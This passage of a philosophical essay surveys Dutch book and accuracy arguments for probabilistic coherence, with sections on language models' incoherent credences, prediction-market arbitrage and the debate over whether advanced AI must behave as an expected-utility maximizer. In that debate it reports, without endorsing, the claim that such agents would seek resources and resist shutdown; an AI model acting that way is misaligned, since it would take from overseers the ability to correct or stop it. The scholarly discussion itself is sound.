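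In *Dutch-Book Arguments Depragmatized* (1996), Christensen objects that this reading places the fault in the agent's bets rather than its beliefs. Suppose an agent has beliefs but no preferences, and is more confident of P than of "P or Q". Something is wrong with its beliefs, and it would be odd to explain this by the bets it would accept if it wanted money. Defenders could respond that a credence is just a disposition to bet. Christensen replies that if credences are defined by their effects on other mental states, those should include effects on other beliefs as well as on preferences. Strongly believing P would then partly consist in strongly believing "P or Q", so nobody could be incoherent in this way, and probabilism is only interesting as a norm if people can break it.

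Christensen proposes that credences are linked to bets by justification rather than by definition. A credence of 2/3 *sanctions as fair* a bet at odds of 2 to 1, whether or not the agent wants to bet. If logic alone is enough to work out how to turn a set of odds into a sure loss, something is wrong with the odds, and also with any single set of beliefs that sanctions all of them. Christensen first applies this to "simple agents", who value only money and value it in proportion to its amount, so that needs such as bus fare don't affect what a bet is worth to them. He then extends the lesson to everyone else.

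Colin Howson and Peter Urbach similarly argue that incoherent credences commit an agent to contradictory claims about which odds are fair. Christensen objects that an agent can have a credence without accepting any claim about bets.

Both arguments have drawn replies. According to Hájek, Susan Vineberg finds "sanctioning as fair" too vague and argues that making it precise reintroduces preferences. Maher criticised Christensen's argument in 1997 and a revised version of it in 2006. One weak point is the step from a credence to a fair price. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates the expected value of a bet by weighting the win by the credence in the event and the loss by 1 minus that credence. If a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, this method makes 0.7 a fair price for a ticket on rain, but only by weighting the loss by 0.3 instead of the forecaster's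 actual credence of 0.5.

If we weight the loss by 0.5 instead, the fair price x satisfies 0.7(1 − x) = 0.5x, so x is about 0.583. The same calculation for a ticket on no rain gives about 0.417. These prices sum to 1, so there is no Dutch book on the two tickets, although the forecaster's credences are as incoherent as before. The standard calculation gives a different result because it treats each credence as if it belonged to a coherent pair.

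Christensen means the argument to show that coherence fits well with other things we believe about degrees of belief and fair odds, not to prove conclusively that coherence is required. That seems right to me. Someone who rejected those intuitions would have no reason to be persuaded by it.

### An argument without bets

Another argument for coherence replaces money with accuracy. The claim is that for any incoherent credences, some coherent assignment is more accurate in every world. The incoherent credences are therefore dominated, and an agent can discover this without knowing which world is actual. De Finetti proved the key result for squared error, and *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) cites his 1974 work for it. James Joyce used this approach to argue for probabilism in 1998, and Richard Pettigrew has since developed it.

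For the Brier score, the proof uses the same picture as the geometric proof of the Dutch book theorem, with c for the agent's credences, c\* for the nearest coherent point and w for a world. The total Brier score in w is the squared distance from w to c. Since every world lies on or beyond the hyperplane through c\*, the triangle with corners c, c\* and w has an angle of at least 90 degrees at c\*. By Pythagoras's theorem and its extension to wider angles,

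|w − c|² ≥ |w − c\*|² + |c − c\*|².

So moving from c to c\* improves the total score in every world by at least the squared distance between them. In the election example, c is (0.5, 0.3, 0.6) and c\* is (0.433, 0.233, 0.667), and the scores are:

| World | Total score of c | Total score of c\* | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate wins | 0.5000 | 0.4867 | 0.0133 |
| Second candidate wins | 0.9000 | 0.8867 | 0.0133 |
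| Someone else wins | 0.7000 | 0.6867 | 0.0133 |

The improvement is the same in all three worlds because they all lie on the hyperplane, so the line from c to c\* meets the line from c\* to each world at exactly 90 degrees. Each of the three credences moves by 0.0667, so the improvement is 3 × 0.0667², or 0.0133. The agent would lose the same amount if it placed bets with the stakes c − c\*.

As with Dutch books, the argument needs a converse, since being dominated would be no criticism if coherent credences were dominated too. Suppose c is coherent and g is any different assignment. When we average the amount by which g's score exceeds c's in each world, using a distribution that produces c, the terms that depend on the world cancel and leave |g − c|², which is positive. So g must score worse than c in at least one world, so it does not dominate c.

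Predd and colleagues prove both directions for a much larger class of scores. A score is *proper* if a forecaster always expects to do best by reporting its actual credence. The Brier score is proper. A forecaster with a credence of 0.6 expects a score of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and a worse score of 0.2425 from reporting 0.65. The absolute difference between credence and outcome is not proper, because the same forecaster would improve its expected score from 0.48 to 0.47 by reporting 0.65.

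The general proof replaces squared distance with a *Bregman divergence*. Every continuous proper score corresponds to a strictly convex function, one whose graph curves upwards throughout. The divergence between two points is how far the graph at one point lies above the tangent drawn at the other. For the Brier score, this is the squared distance. For other scores, the divergence may not be symmetric, but there is still a nearest coherent point, and an inequality like the one above still holds. The theorem covers the logarithmic score, which gives an infinite penalty for being certain and wrong.

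The accuracy argument doesn't need a bettor or any assumption about the value of money. It does use something like a package principle, because it adds up the scores for separate events. This is less of a problem than it was for bets, because *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination* (Pruss, 2021) extends the theorem to scores that are not sums.

### Why measure accuracy that way?

Whether dominance favours coherent credences also depends on the choice of score. *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* (Norton, 2017) replaces the square in the Brier score with other powers of the error. With three or more exclusive outcomes, dominance favours coherent credences only when the power is exactly 2.

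Suppose an election has three candidates, one of whom must win, and a forecaster gives each a credence of 1/3. If the score is the total absolute error, the forecaster scores 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3, or about 1.33, whoever is elected. Giving all three a credence of 0 is incoherent, but it always scores exactly 1, which is a lower error. If errors are cubed, the coherent forecaster scores 0.370, while giving each candidate 0.414 scores 0.343. Norton's example has 28 outcomes and a power of 4, where the best equal credences are 1/4 each and so sum to 7.

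Norton objects that the accuracy argument is circular. Closeness to the truth does not determine which score to use, and people who want the argument to yield probabilities choose a score that does so. The Brier score even rewards incoherent forecasters for misreporting their credences. Someone with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain, who weights each outcome by those credences, gets the best expected score by reporting 0.583 and 0.417. These figures match the betting prices above, and for the same reason.

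Joyce tried to derive the result from more basic conditions on a measure of accuracy. The 1998 version used six conditions, including a symmetry condition that only the square satisfies among the power rules. Joyce later conceded that the six were "not all well justified", and in 2009 relied on the weaker condition that no reasonable score makes a coherent assignment worse in every world than an incoherent one. Norton cites Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew, who ask in response why coherent assignments should have this privilege.

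Joyce answers that a score is a poor measure of what we want from credences if it rules out any coherent assignment in advance, since any such assignment could match the known chances. For example, if someone learned that the three candidates were drawing lots with equal chances, the right credences would be 1/3 each. Norton would presumably reply that matching credences to chances is already a commitment to probabilities. That is true, but it is a much more modest commitment than probabilism because it covers only cases where the chances are known.

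The objection matters less when the scoring rule is already fixed. If a forecasting tournament uses the Brier score, then for any incoherent set of forecasts, some coherent set would score better however the events turn out. This gives entrants a reason to be coherent that doesn't depend on a theory of epistemic value.

### What if the evidence rules out the better credences?

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson raised a different worry in 2012. The theorem guarantees that some coherent assignment is more accurate in every world, but not that the agent's evidence permits that assignment. Suppose that in the original election, officials will choose the winner by lot, and the agent knows that the first candidate has exactly half the tickets. Its credence of 0.5 in A is then exactly right, but moving to the nearest coherent assignment would lower it to 0.433.

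Every assignment that dominates the agent's credences has the wrong credence in A. A rival that kept the credence in A at 0.5 would have to do better in every world on the other two questions alone. But credences of 0.3 in B and 0.6 in "A or B" are coherent when taken by themselves, so by the converse theorem no assignment dominates them. An agent that puts its evidence first might reasonably ask why it should care about being dominated by assignments it isn't allowed to adopt.

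Defenders can reply that the theorem diagnoses a fault without prescribing the cure, but this only goes so far if the supposed fault consists in being worse than a forbidden alternative. A better reply compares *expected* scores under the chances that the evidence leaves open. Pettigrew has developed arguments of this kind. Here, the agent could keep A at 0.5 and change the other two credences to 0.2 and 0.7. This assignment is coherent, although it scores worse than the original if the second candidate wins (0.98 against 0.90). But let b be the unknown chance of B, so that the chance of "A or B" is 0.5 + b. The expected scores differ by

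(0.3 − b)² + (0.1 − b)² − 2(0.2 − b)² = 0.02.

The coherent assignment is therefore better by 0.02 on average, whatever the second candidate's chance is. The agent can fix its incoherence and keep what it knows about A if it judges accuracy by chances instead of by individual worlds. This requires an extra assumption about how chances bear on accuracy, so the argument no longer rests only on dominance in every world.

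### Do these norms apply to language models?

We wouldn't call a toaster irrational for lacking coherent credences. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) call such things *arational*, meaning that norms of rationality don't apply to them, and conclude that whether language models are arational depends on their training.

Even if a model has internal states that represent the world, those states aren't automatically beliefs. Someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant hasn't made a mistake, but someone who falsely believes it has, because beliefs are supposed to be true. The internal states of a model that has only been pretrained are supposed to help predict text. If a false but simple picture of the world predicts the text better than a true one, the false picture serves that purpose better. The same goes for coherence. People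 contradict each other, so learning to reproduce their writing doesn't require a model to avoid contradictions.

If developers train a model further by rewarding truthful answers, its internal states may come to have truth as part of their function, and Hofweber and colleagues conclude that norms of coherence then apply. They think that training on text selected for its truth, or connecting a model to the world through a camera, might have the same effect. They also recognise that human feedback poses a difficulty because raters reward what they *believe* to be true. Rewards for solutions that a program can check seem to avoid this problem, at least for the questions they cover. However, rewarding a model for correct answers does not reward it for reporting accurate probabilities.

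The paper proposes to define a model's credence in p by the probabilities it gives to possible replies to the question "Is it the case that p?" The credence is the total probability of replies that amount to yes, divided by the total probability of replies that amount to either yes or no. If a model gives 0.42 to forms of yes, 0.28 to forms of no and the rest to evasions, its credence in p is 0.42 / 0.70, or 0.6. Because "not p" is a separate question, the definition allows a model to be incoherent, as it should if coherence is to be a norm that models can break.

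On this definition, a model's answers belong to a single reasoner even across separate sessions, because the same network determines the reply to every question and each credence belongs to the model. Separate sessions are therefore unlike Jack and Jill, two people who lose money together without either being irrational.

I find the case for fine-tuned models plausible but far from settled, because it depends on how training gives an internal state its function. The accuracy theorem doesn't depend on this, since it applies to any list of numbers scored against the truth, including numbers from a system with no beliefs. A developer who wants accurate probabilities and scores them with a proper rule has a reason to prefer coherent ones, even if the model isn't subject to any norms.

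## Are incoherent agents exploitable or only worse off than they could be?

The Dutch book theorem shows that if an agent's credences are incoherent, there is a set of bets that are each fair by those credences but together guarantee a loss. Whether anyone can exploit this depends on how the agent behaves and whom it deals with. Even if nobody can, the agent may still do worse than it could have.

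### What a bettor needs

To make a guaranteed profit from an incoherent agent, a bettor has to know the agent's prices, and the agent has to accept stakes large enough to be worth the trouble. The agent must also bet according to its stated credences and keep them fixed until the last bet. Suppose the agent in the election example has bought tickets on A and B for 0.5 and 0.3, then notices the inconsistency and raises its credence in "A or B" from 0.6 to 0.8. The bettor can no longer buy that ticket for 0.6. The bettor has collected 0.8 and owes 1 if either candidate wins, so a profit is no longer guaranteed.

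A *money pump* is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz argues that money pumps and Dutch books both work only against an agent that decides on each offer separately. The agent in Schick's objection, by contrast, refuses the third bet because it already holds the first two.

A language model that answers each question in a separate session cannot consider the bets it is offered together. Its parameters also stay the same between sessions, and a bettor can question it as often as they like. In these respects, a model is easier to exploit than a person. But exploiting it also requires that it bet in line with the credences it states, which is doubtful.

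### Incoherent credences that are safe from Dutch books

Hedden (2014), in *Incoherence without Exploitability*, argues that some incoherent agents cannot be exploited even if they care only about money and take every bet they consider worthwhile. To calculate fair prices, Hedden weights the loss by the agent's actual credence in "not A", the method that gave 0.583 and 0.417 for the incoherent rain forecaster. The fair price of a ticket on A is therefore the credence in A divided by the sum of the credences in A and "not A". It equals the credence in A only if the two credences sum to 1, a condition Hedden calls *negation coherence*.

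Hedden's example has three worlds, which could be wins for three election candidates. The agent's credences are:

| Event | Credence in the event | Credence in its negation |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three wins (certain) | 0.9 | 0 |
| The first candidate wins | 0.7 | 0 |
| The second candidate does not win | 0.8 | 0 |
| The third candidate does not win | 0.8 | 0 |

These credences are incoherent, since the agent is less than certain of a certainty. But suppose the first candidate wins. Every event in the left-hand column then happens, and the agent had positive credence in each and zero credence in its negation. A bet that loses money if one of these events happens has negative expected value for the agent, because the agent gives zero credence to the outcome in which the bet pays. The agent therefore refuses every bet that would lose money in that world, so no set of bets it accepts can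 lose money in every world.

This agent is safe from Dutch books but still bets badly. By the same calculation, it will pay the full price of 1 for a ticket on the first candidate, although its credence that this candidate will win is only 0.7. It can then lose 1 but cannot gain anything.

Only some of the agents that violate negation coherence can avoid a Dutch book in the way the example describes, and agents that satisfy it cannot. Hedden concludes that Dutch books can show only that agents satisfying negation coherence should also be coherent in other ways. Negation coherence needs a separate defence, and Hedden doubts that a good one exists. Someone who accepts intuitionistic logic, for instance, might violate negation coherence on principle.

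One reply is that a credence is a disposition to bet at the matching price, as de Finetti thought. Hedden accepts that the objection fails on that view, but sees no reason to treat betting differently from other behaviour. Another reply, which raises a problem Hedden acknowledges, is that when credences aren't additive, expected values depend on how the outcomes are listed. Suppose an agent gives each of three candidates a credence of 0.2 but gives "the second or the third wins" a credence of 0.8. It considers a bet that pays 3 if the first candidate wins and costs 1 otherwise. If it lists three outcomes, the expected value is 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.2, so it should accept. If it lists two, the value is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so it should refuse. The agent therefore has no settled verdict on the bet, and this can be shown without anyone betting against it.

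Alexander Pruss, in *Avoiding Dutch Books Despite Inconsistent Credences*, removes this instability by valuing an agent's holdings as a whole. For holdings that never pay a negative amount, he adds up the credences that the payoff exceeds each successive level. In the original election example, a ticket on A is worth 0.5. Tickets on A and B together pay 1 if either candidate wins, so they are worth 0.6, and an agent that already has the first will pay only 0.1 for the second. The bettor collects 0.6 for the two tickets and pays 0.6 for the ticket on "A or B", so the profit disappears. The agent's credences don't have to be additive, but it must never give an event a higher credence than another event it guarantees. The agent must also remember what it holds, which a model in separate sessions can't do.

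### How incoherent, and when less is better

Real reasoners are rarely perfectly coherent, so it matters whether a small departure from coherence is better than a large one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats a Dutch book as a pass-or-fail test, since the size of the guaranteed loss depends on the stakes. Limiting the stakes makes it possible to compare degrees of incoherence, an approach that *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) traces to papers by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane in 2002 and 2003.

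The amount a bettor can be sure of winning from an incoherent agent depends on how the stakes are limited. Guaranteed profit, as defined earlier, caps the *total* stake at 1. It equals the smallest amount for which the agent could become coherent without changing any credence by more than that amount. If *each* bet is capped at 1 instead, the most a bettor can be sure of winning equals the smallest *total* change to the credences that would restore coherence. For the election agent, the two figures are 0.067 and 0.2. If the agent makes the same mistake about ten unrelated elections, the first figure stays at 0.067, because spreading a fixed stake over ten equal errors earns no more than betting on one, while the second rises to 2. Julia Staffel has argued for measures of the second kind, which reflect an agent's overall incoherence. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* credits De Bona and Finger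 (2015) with showing that measures by betting loss and by distance coincide.

De Bona and Staffel asked when an agent that can't become fully coherent still gains by becoming less incoherent. The answer depends on the direction in which its credences change. Let d be the distance from the agent's credences c to the nearest coherent point c\*. Moving a fraction t of the way from c to c\* improves the agent's total Brier score in every world by at least t(2 − t)d². This follows from the right angle used in the accuracy argument. In the election example, moving halfway gives credences of 0.467, 0.267 and 0.633. The guaranteed profit against the agent falls from 0.067 to 0.033, and its score improves by 0.01 whoever wins, which is three quarters of the improvement from moving all the way.

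Other ways of becoming less incoherent carry no such guarantee. The agent could become fully coherent by lowering its credence in A from 0.5 to 0.3 and leaving its other credences unchanged. If the first candidate then won, its total score would worsen from 0.50 to 0.74. So a fall in measured incoherence during training does not by itself show that the answers have become more accurate.

### What incoherence has cost people

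Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched the psychological literature for evidence that incoherence harms people. They used "coherence" broadly, to cover consistent preferences as well as probabilities. A money pump exploits someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will keep paying a little for each exchange. They found 107 articles on the subject but no demonstration of a person being exploited in this way.

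Arkes and colleagues found more evidence about *preference reversals*, in which a person chooses one lottery but puts a higher price on another. Suppose someone prefers lottery A to lottery B but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader sells them B for $5, swaps it for A, and buys A back for $3. The person has then lost $2 and has no ticket. Of the 1,036 articles they found, only four tested whether people who made such reversals lost money as a result. People mostly learned to avoid the loss. In one experiment, the rate of reversals fell from 33% to below 5% after nine rounds of such trades. In another, a group that had made 55 reversals made only one after three trades.

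A survey of about 1,000 researchers asked for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. It drew ten suggestions, and those who ran it judged that only one, a study of betting, deserved further scrutiny. In that study and a similar earlier one, people placed bets that treated a combination of events as more probable than one of its parts, but neither study tested whether they would keep doing so once someone exploited them. In another study, of more than 800 people, those whose choices over time were inconsistent even earned more on average than those with consistent choices.

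Arkes and colleagues say that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm doesn't show that it is harmless. Few researchers had looked, and failed searches may have gone unpublished. One study they rely on shows how hard the question is to test. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, almost all economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer, and found that how consistent their beliefs were didn't correlate with how accurate those beliefs were. But the men's beliefs didn't explain their decisions about taking the test either. If the beliefs had so little influence on what the men did, incoherence in them can hardly have done much harm. A zero correlation is also compatible with the accuracy theorem, which compares an agent's credences with a better version of the same credences, not with other people's.

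The experiments on learning are harder to apply to language models. A person who loses money in a trade can change their prices before the next one, but a deployed model with no memory of earlier sessions will keep offering much the same prices until its developer intervenes.

### Collecting real money from inconsistent prices

Prediction markets satisfy more of the bettor's conditions, because their prices are public offers to trade. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, a YES share in an outcome pays $1 if it happens and a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't. If exactly one of several outcomes must happen, a trader who can buy a YES share in each for less than $1 in total is sure of a profit. This trade is called *arbitrage* and uses the same arithmetic as a Dutch book.

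*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) studied arbitrage in Polymarket contracts that settled between April 2024 and April 2025. Some opportunities lay within one market, while others linked two. For example, one market might be on which football team will win and another on whether Team A will win by at least two goals. Team A can't win by two goals without winning, so a contract on the two-goal win shouldn't cost more than a contract on Team A winning. Comparing every set of contracts would be impractical, so the researchers filtered them by topic and timing and used language models to find logical connections. They estimated that traders had made about $40 million from the two kinds of arbitrage.

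Even here, a violation does not always give a trader a certain or immediate profit. Saguillo and colleagues point out that a trader places the orders separately, so one may succeed while another fails, leaving the trader with a risky bet. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, add that a trader who buys a complete set of YES shares normally has to wait for the event to be settled before collecting, which ties up their money.

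NO shares are different because Polymarket lets traders convert some combinations of them immediately. With three possible outcomes A, B and C, a NO share in A and a NO share in B together pay $1 if A or B happens and $2 if C happens. This is the same as $1 in cash plus a YES share in C, and Polymarket will exchange the two NO shares for that cash and YES share, but not the reverse. Gebele and colleagues found that price violations on the NO side were much rarer and tended to disappear faster. They estimated profits of $1.086 million from strategies that used the conversion and only $32,000 from holding complete sets until settlement.

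These totals are far below the $40 million in the earlier study, but the two studies cover different periods and count different trades. Gebele and colleagues looked only at sets of mutually exclusive outcomes. For the conversion strategies, they counted a trade only if the trader had acquired all the necessary shares within about ten seconds beforehand. Both studies show that people profit from incoherent prices when the prices are public and the trades are possible. They don't show that any one trader was incoherent, since a market's prices come from many people who may each be coherent but disagree.

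### Do language models act on their stated credences?

Andrews summarizes *Dutch Books and Money Pumps* (2025), in which Alina Chadwick, Anson Kahng and Jens Kipper constructed Dutch books from language models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from the models' circular preferences. They then repaired the answers in post-processing. Someone could profit from these Dutch books only if the model, or software that relies on its answers, traded at the prices those answers imply.

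Whether a model that prices bets by Hedden's method can be exploited depends on how it is incoherent. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted that language models' credences in a claim and its negation would sum to less than 1, and that bookmakers could exploit this. Hedden's method would prevent that, because the model's prices for the pair would add up to 1. The same paper reports that ChatGPT also failed to recognize when two sentences were equivalent, which exposed it to other Dutch books. If it priced the same ticket at 0.4 under one description and 0.6 under another, and its credences in each description and its negation summed to 1, Hedden's method would leave those prices unchanged.

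*LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that any system that works by predicting the next word is inevitably exploitable, because its probabilities are guaranteed to be incoherent and its preferences circular. Even if that is right, the failures could be rare. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 models and found that their preferences were generally not circular. The exceptions were all in versions trained for chat or for following instructions. An exploiter would still have to find the questions on which a model fails. Andrews and Sarkar have measured how much guaranteed profit could be made from the incoherent probabilities of much newer models.

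In *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether models' choices follow from their stated beliefs. They gave models information about patients and asked for the probability of a condition. In a separate session, each model received the same information and had to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The tasks concerned heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. The models, since overtaken by newer systems, were Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1, and GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning effort.

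The main test uses the true diagnosis, which the model never sees. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% probability of heart disease. If that figure captures everything it knows about their risk, it should diagnose those who turn out to be ill no more often than those who turn out to be well. If it diagnoses the ill patients more often, it must be using information that the 30% leaves out. The test assumes nothing about how the model weighs a missed diagnosis against a false alarm, and it allows for random variation in the model's choices.

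All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test, though often by a small margin. Knowing the true diagnosis improved predictions of DeepSeek's choices in the fever task by about 23%, but in several other cases the improvement was under 1%. Part of the effect might come from a model treating some kinds of patient differently for reasons unrelated to the probability. When the researchers controlled for the patient information, the effect remained statistically significant in 12 of the 16 cases.

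A second test checked whether a model became more willing to diagnose a condition as its stated probability rose. When the choice was between diagnosing the condition and ruling it out, only Llama violated this pattern, and only in the diabetes task. Violations were more common when one of the options was to defer. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had no violations in any task.

Stated probabilities are therefore a useful but imperfect guide to what these models do. A bettor who relied on them would sometimes find the model unwilling to trade at the expected price, and a developer who made them coherent might not change the model's choices. Yamin and colleagues also checked whether each model's probability for a patient equalled the average of the probabilities it gave after learning one more fact, weighted by how likely each possible value of that fact was. Models whose choices matched their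 beliefs more closely did not consistently do better on this check.

### Must advanced AI avoid dominated strategies?

The idea that incoherence leaves an agent worse off than it could be also supports a prediction about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, has argued that a sufficiently capable agent will look coherent to us, because otherwise it would be throwing away things it wants. In this debate, coherence covers preferences as well as credences. According to the argument, an agent will sometimes pursue a dominated strategy unless it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility, and highly capable agents won't pursue dominated strategies, so they will act as if they were maximizing expected utility. People who make this argument often add that such agents would tend to seek resources and resist being shut down.

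In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, replies that no theorem supports the first step. In the theorem usually cited, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent acts as an expected utility maximizer if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. That result doesn't involve dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies but assumes two of the four axioms.

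Money pumps could supply the missing step if they showed that breaking any of the axioms leads to a dominated strategy. Thornley concentrates on *completeness*, the axiom that for any two options an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An agent can lack a preference without being indifferent, even when it has to choose. Someone who is indifferent between $10 in one jar and $10 in another will prefer whichever jar gets an extra dollar. But a person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none after a dollar is added to the egg. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*, and an agent with one has incomplete preferences.

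Such an agent seems open to a money pump. It starts with the egg and a dollar and swaps them for the album, since it has no preference between the album and what it gives up. It then swaps the album for the egg alone, for the same reason, and has lost a dollar it could have kept.

However, its preferences never required it to make both trades. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Under this rule, the agent keeps the album once it has given up the egg and the dollar. The rule protects the agent from every money pump of this kind.

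The rule doesn't require an agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which trades are coming, can predict its own later choices, and has no circular preferences. Suppose it turns down A and later has to choose between B and C. If it likes B less than A, the rule excludes B. Excluding B goes against its preferences only if it likes B more than C. But then it also likes C less than A, so both later options are worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down A.

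One reply from defenders of the original argument is that decision theory describes behaviour, not what goes on inside an agent. An agent that follows the rule will refuse to swap the album for the egg, just as if it preferred the album. An observer could therefore describe its behaviour with complete preferences over entire histories of trades. But an observer could describe almost any behaviour that way, even behaviour that looks aimless, so the description is little help in predicting what the agent will do next.

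John Wentworth and David Lorell have developed a stronger reply, which is that gaps in an agent's preferences can make it worse off without any sequence of bad trades. Suppose an agent judges outcomes on two criteria and prefers one outcome to another only if it is better on both. A coin toss will decide which of two trades it is offered. On heads, the trade adds 3 on the first criterion and takes away 1 on the second, and on tails the gain and loss are reversed. The agent gains nothing if it plans to refuse either trade, but can expect to gain 1 on each criterion if it plans to accept either one. Accepting is therefore the better plan by the agent's own standards, even though once the coin has landed it has no preference between accepting the trade and refusing it.

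An agent that avoids every such mistake and can randomize its choices will act within any one of these problems as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the two criteria. This makes it more like the maximizer Yudkowsky describes. But it can accept both trades without changing its preferences, and it can use different weights in the next problem. The reply is a good argument for planning ahead, but a weaker one for the prediction that advanced AI will have a single, fixed ranking of outcomes.

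To follow Thornley's rule, an agent must also keep a record of the options it has turned down. An AI agent with persistent memory could do this, but a model that handles each trade in a new session could not. It might swap the egg and the dollar for the album in one session and the album for the egg in another.

### Ranges of probability

Credences can have gaps too. In the theory of *imprecise probabilities*, which Peter Walley set out in a 1991 book, an agent's highest buying price for a ticket may be below its lowest selling price. At prices in between, it is not committed to buying or selling, and a small improvement in the price need not change this, as with the egg and the album.

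Walley separates two requirements that coincide when there is only one price. An agent *avoids sure loss* if no set of trades it accepts loses money in every world. With finitely many tickets, this holds exactly when at least one probability distribution fits within all its price ranges. The stricter requirement is that the agent's prices also fully reflect one another. Take again the election agent that buys at 0.1 below its original credences and sells at 0.1 above them:

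| Ticket | Stated prices (buy, sell) | Best prices implied by all its trades (buy, sell) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| B | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.3 |
| A or B | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.7 |

Nobody can exploit this agent for a sure loss, because the coherent credences 0.433, 0.233 and 0.667 fit within its ranges. But it still misses trades that are good by its own standards. It will pay 0.4 for a ticket on A and 0.2 for one on B, and together these pay exactly what a ticket on "A or B" pays. Yet it refuses that single ticket at 0.55, although it would pay up to 0.6 for the same payoffs in two parts.

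Adam Elga has raised a further problem that resembles the coin-toss case. Suppose an agent's credence in some event ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent is offered a bet that loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it doesn't, and then a second bet with the payoffs reversed. The expected value of each bet ranges from −$2.50 to $7.50, so the agent may decline both. Declining both is a dominated strategy, because accepting both would have earned a certain $5, although the agent has lost nothing. A version of Thornley's rule would help. Under this rule, an agent that declined the first bet should accept the second, because it should not settle for nothing after turning down the chance of a certain $5.

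Andrews discusses a related model in which an agent judges every option by the least favourable distribution in a set. This agent would reject each of Elga's bets on its own, since each has a worst-case value of −$2.50, but would accept both together. The model allows for *ambiguity aversion*, a preference for known risks over unknown ones, which some people might want in an AI system that faces real uncertainty. Andrews cites experiments in which language models showed this preference. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* also lists several projects that train classifiers to output probability intervals, or calculate intervals for a language model by comparing several versions of it.

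Incomplete preferences and imprecise credences thus weaken the case for coherence in the same way. An agent can avoid a guaranteed loss without assigning a single probability to every event, just as it can avoid a money pump without a complete ranking of outcomes. But most software that uses a language model gets a single probability from it and acts on that. If a program will both buy and sell bets at that probability, or make equivalent decisions, it has no gap between its buying and selling prices to protect it, and the original Dutch book theorem applies.

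## Can a reasoner with limited computing power be fully coherent?

The Dutch book theorems assume an agent can work out what coherence requires. Real systems have limited time for this, and for some sets of claims no amount of time would be enough.

### Certainty about every logical truth

A logical truth holds in every world, so a coherent agent must give it a credence of 1, a requirement philosophers call *logical omniscience*. The requirement extends to mathematics if worlds where the mathematics is wrong are excluded. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) discuss the claim that the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is a 7. This claim is either true in every remaining world or false in every one, so the only coherent credence is 1 or 0, whichever is correct. Yet someone who hasn't calculated the digit might sensibly give the claim a credence of 0.1, since there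 are ten possible digits.

A bettor who has calculated the digit can exploit the agent's credence of 0.1. If the digit is a 7, the bettor buys the ticket from the agent for 0.1 and collects 1. If it isn't, the bettor sells the agent the ticket for 0.1 and pays nothing out. The agent loses only because the bettor has done more arithmetic, which seems a poor reason to call the agent irrational.

Garber similarly argues in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* that not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds, yet coherence forbids uncertainty only about the prime.

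Garber also argues that assuming logical omniscience distorts the theory of ordinary scientific evidence. Astronomers had known about an anomaly in Mercury's orbit for over half a century when Einstein used it in 1915 to support general relativity. Conditionalizing on a claim that already has credence 1 changes nothing, so the anomaly could not have raised Einstein's credence in the theory. According to Garber, it rose when Einstein discovered that the theory *implied* the anomaly. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known this as soon as it considered the theory.

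### Early attempts to relax the demand

In 1967, Ian Hacking proposed that logical facts should constrain a person's credences only once the person knows them. If A implies B, for instance, B must be at least as probable as A only after someone has proved the implication. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't specify what the credences should be before the proof, when a person may already have good grounds to suspect that A implies B.

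Garber's own solution, published in 1983, keeps coherence but changes the list of worlds. A scientist works with a short list of claims, such as a hypothesis h, some evidence e, and "h implies e". Garber treats "h implies e" as a simple claim with no internal structure, so it is true in some worlds and false in others. To tie the claim to its meaning, Garber adds the condition that e must be true whenever h and "h implies e" are both true. Garber proves that an agent can meet this condition and still give every such claim of implication a credence strictly between 0 and 1, except where a tautology would have to imply a contradiction.

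This lets a reasoner learn logic by conditionalization. Suppose a scientist is already certain of e and has a credence of 0.3 in h, 0.4 in "h implies e", and 0.2 in both together. If she then proves the implication, her credence in h rises to 0.2 / 0.4 = 0.5.

But the same method permits almost any credence in "h implies e", even when the proof is easy. It also protects the scientist from Dutch books only by counting logically impossible worlds as possible. A bettor who had already proved the implication could still take her money without risk.

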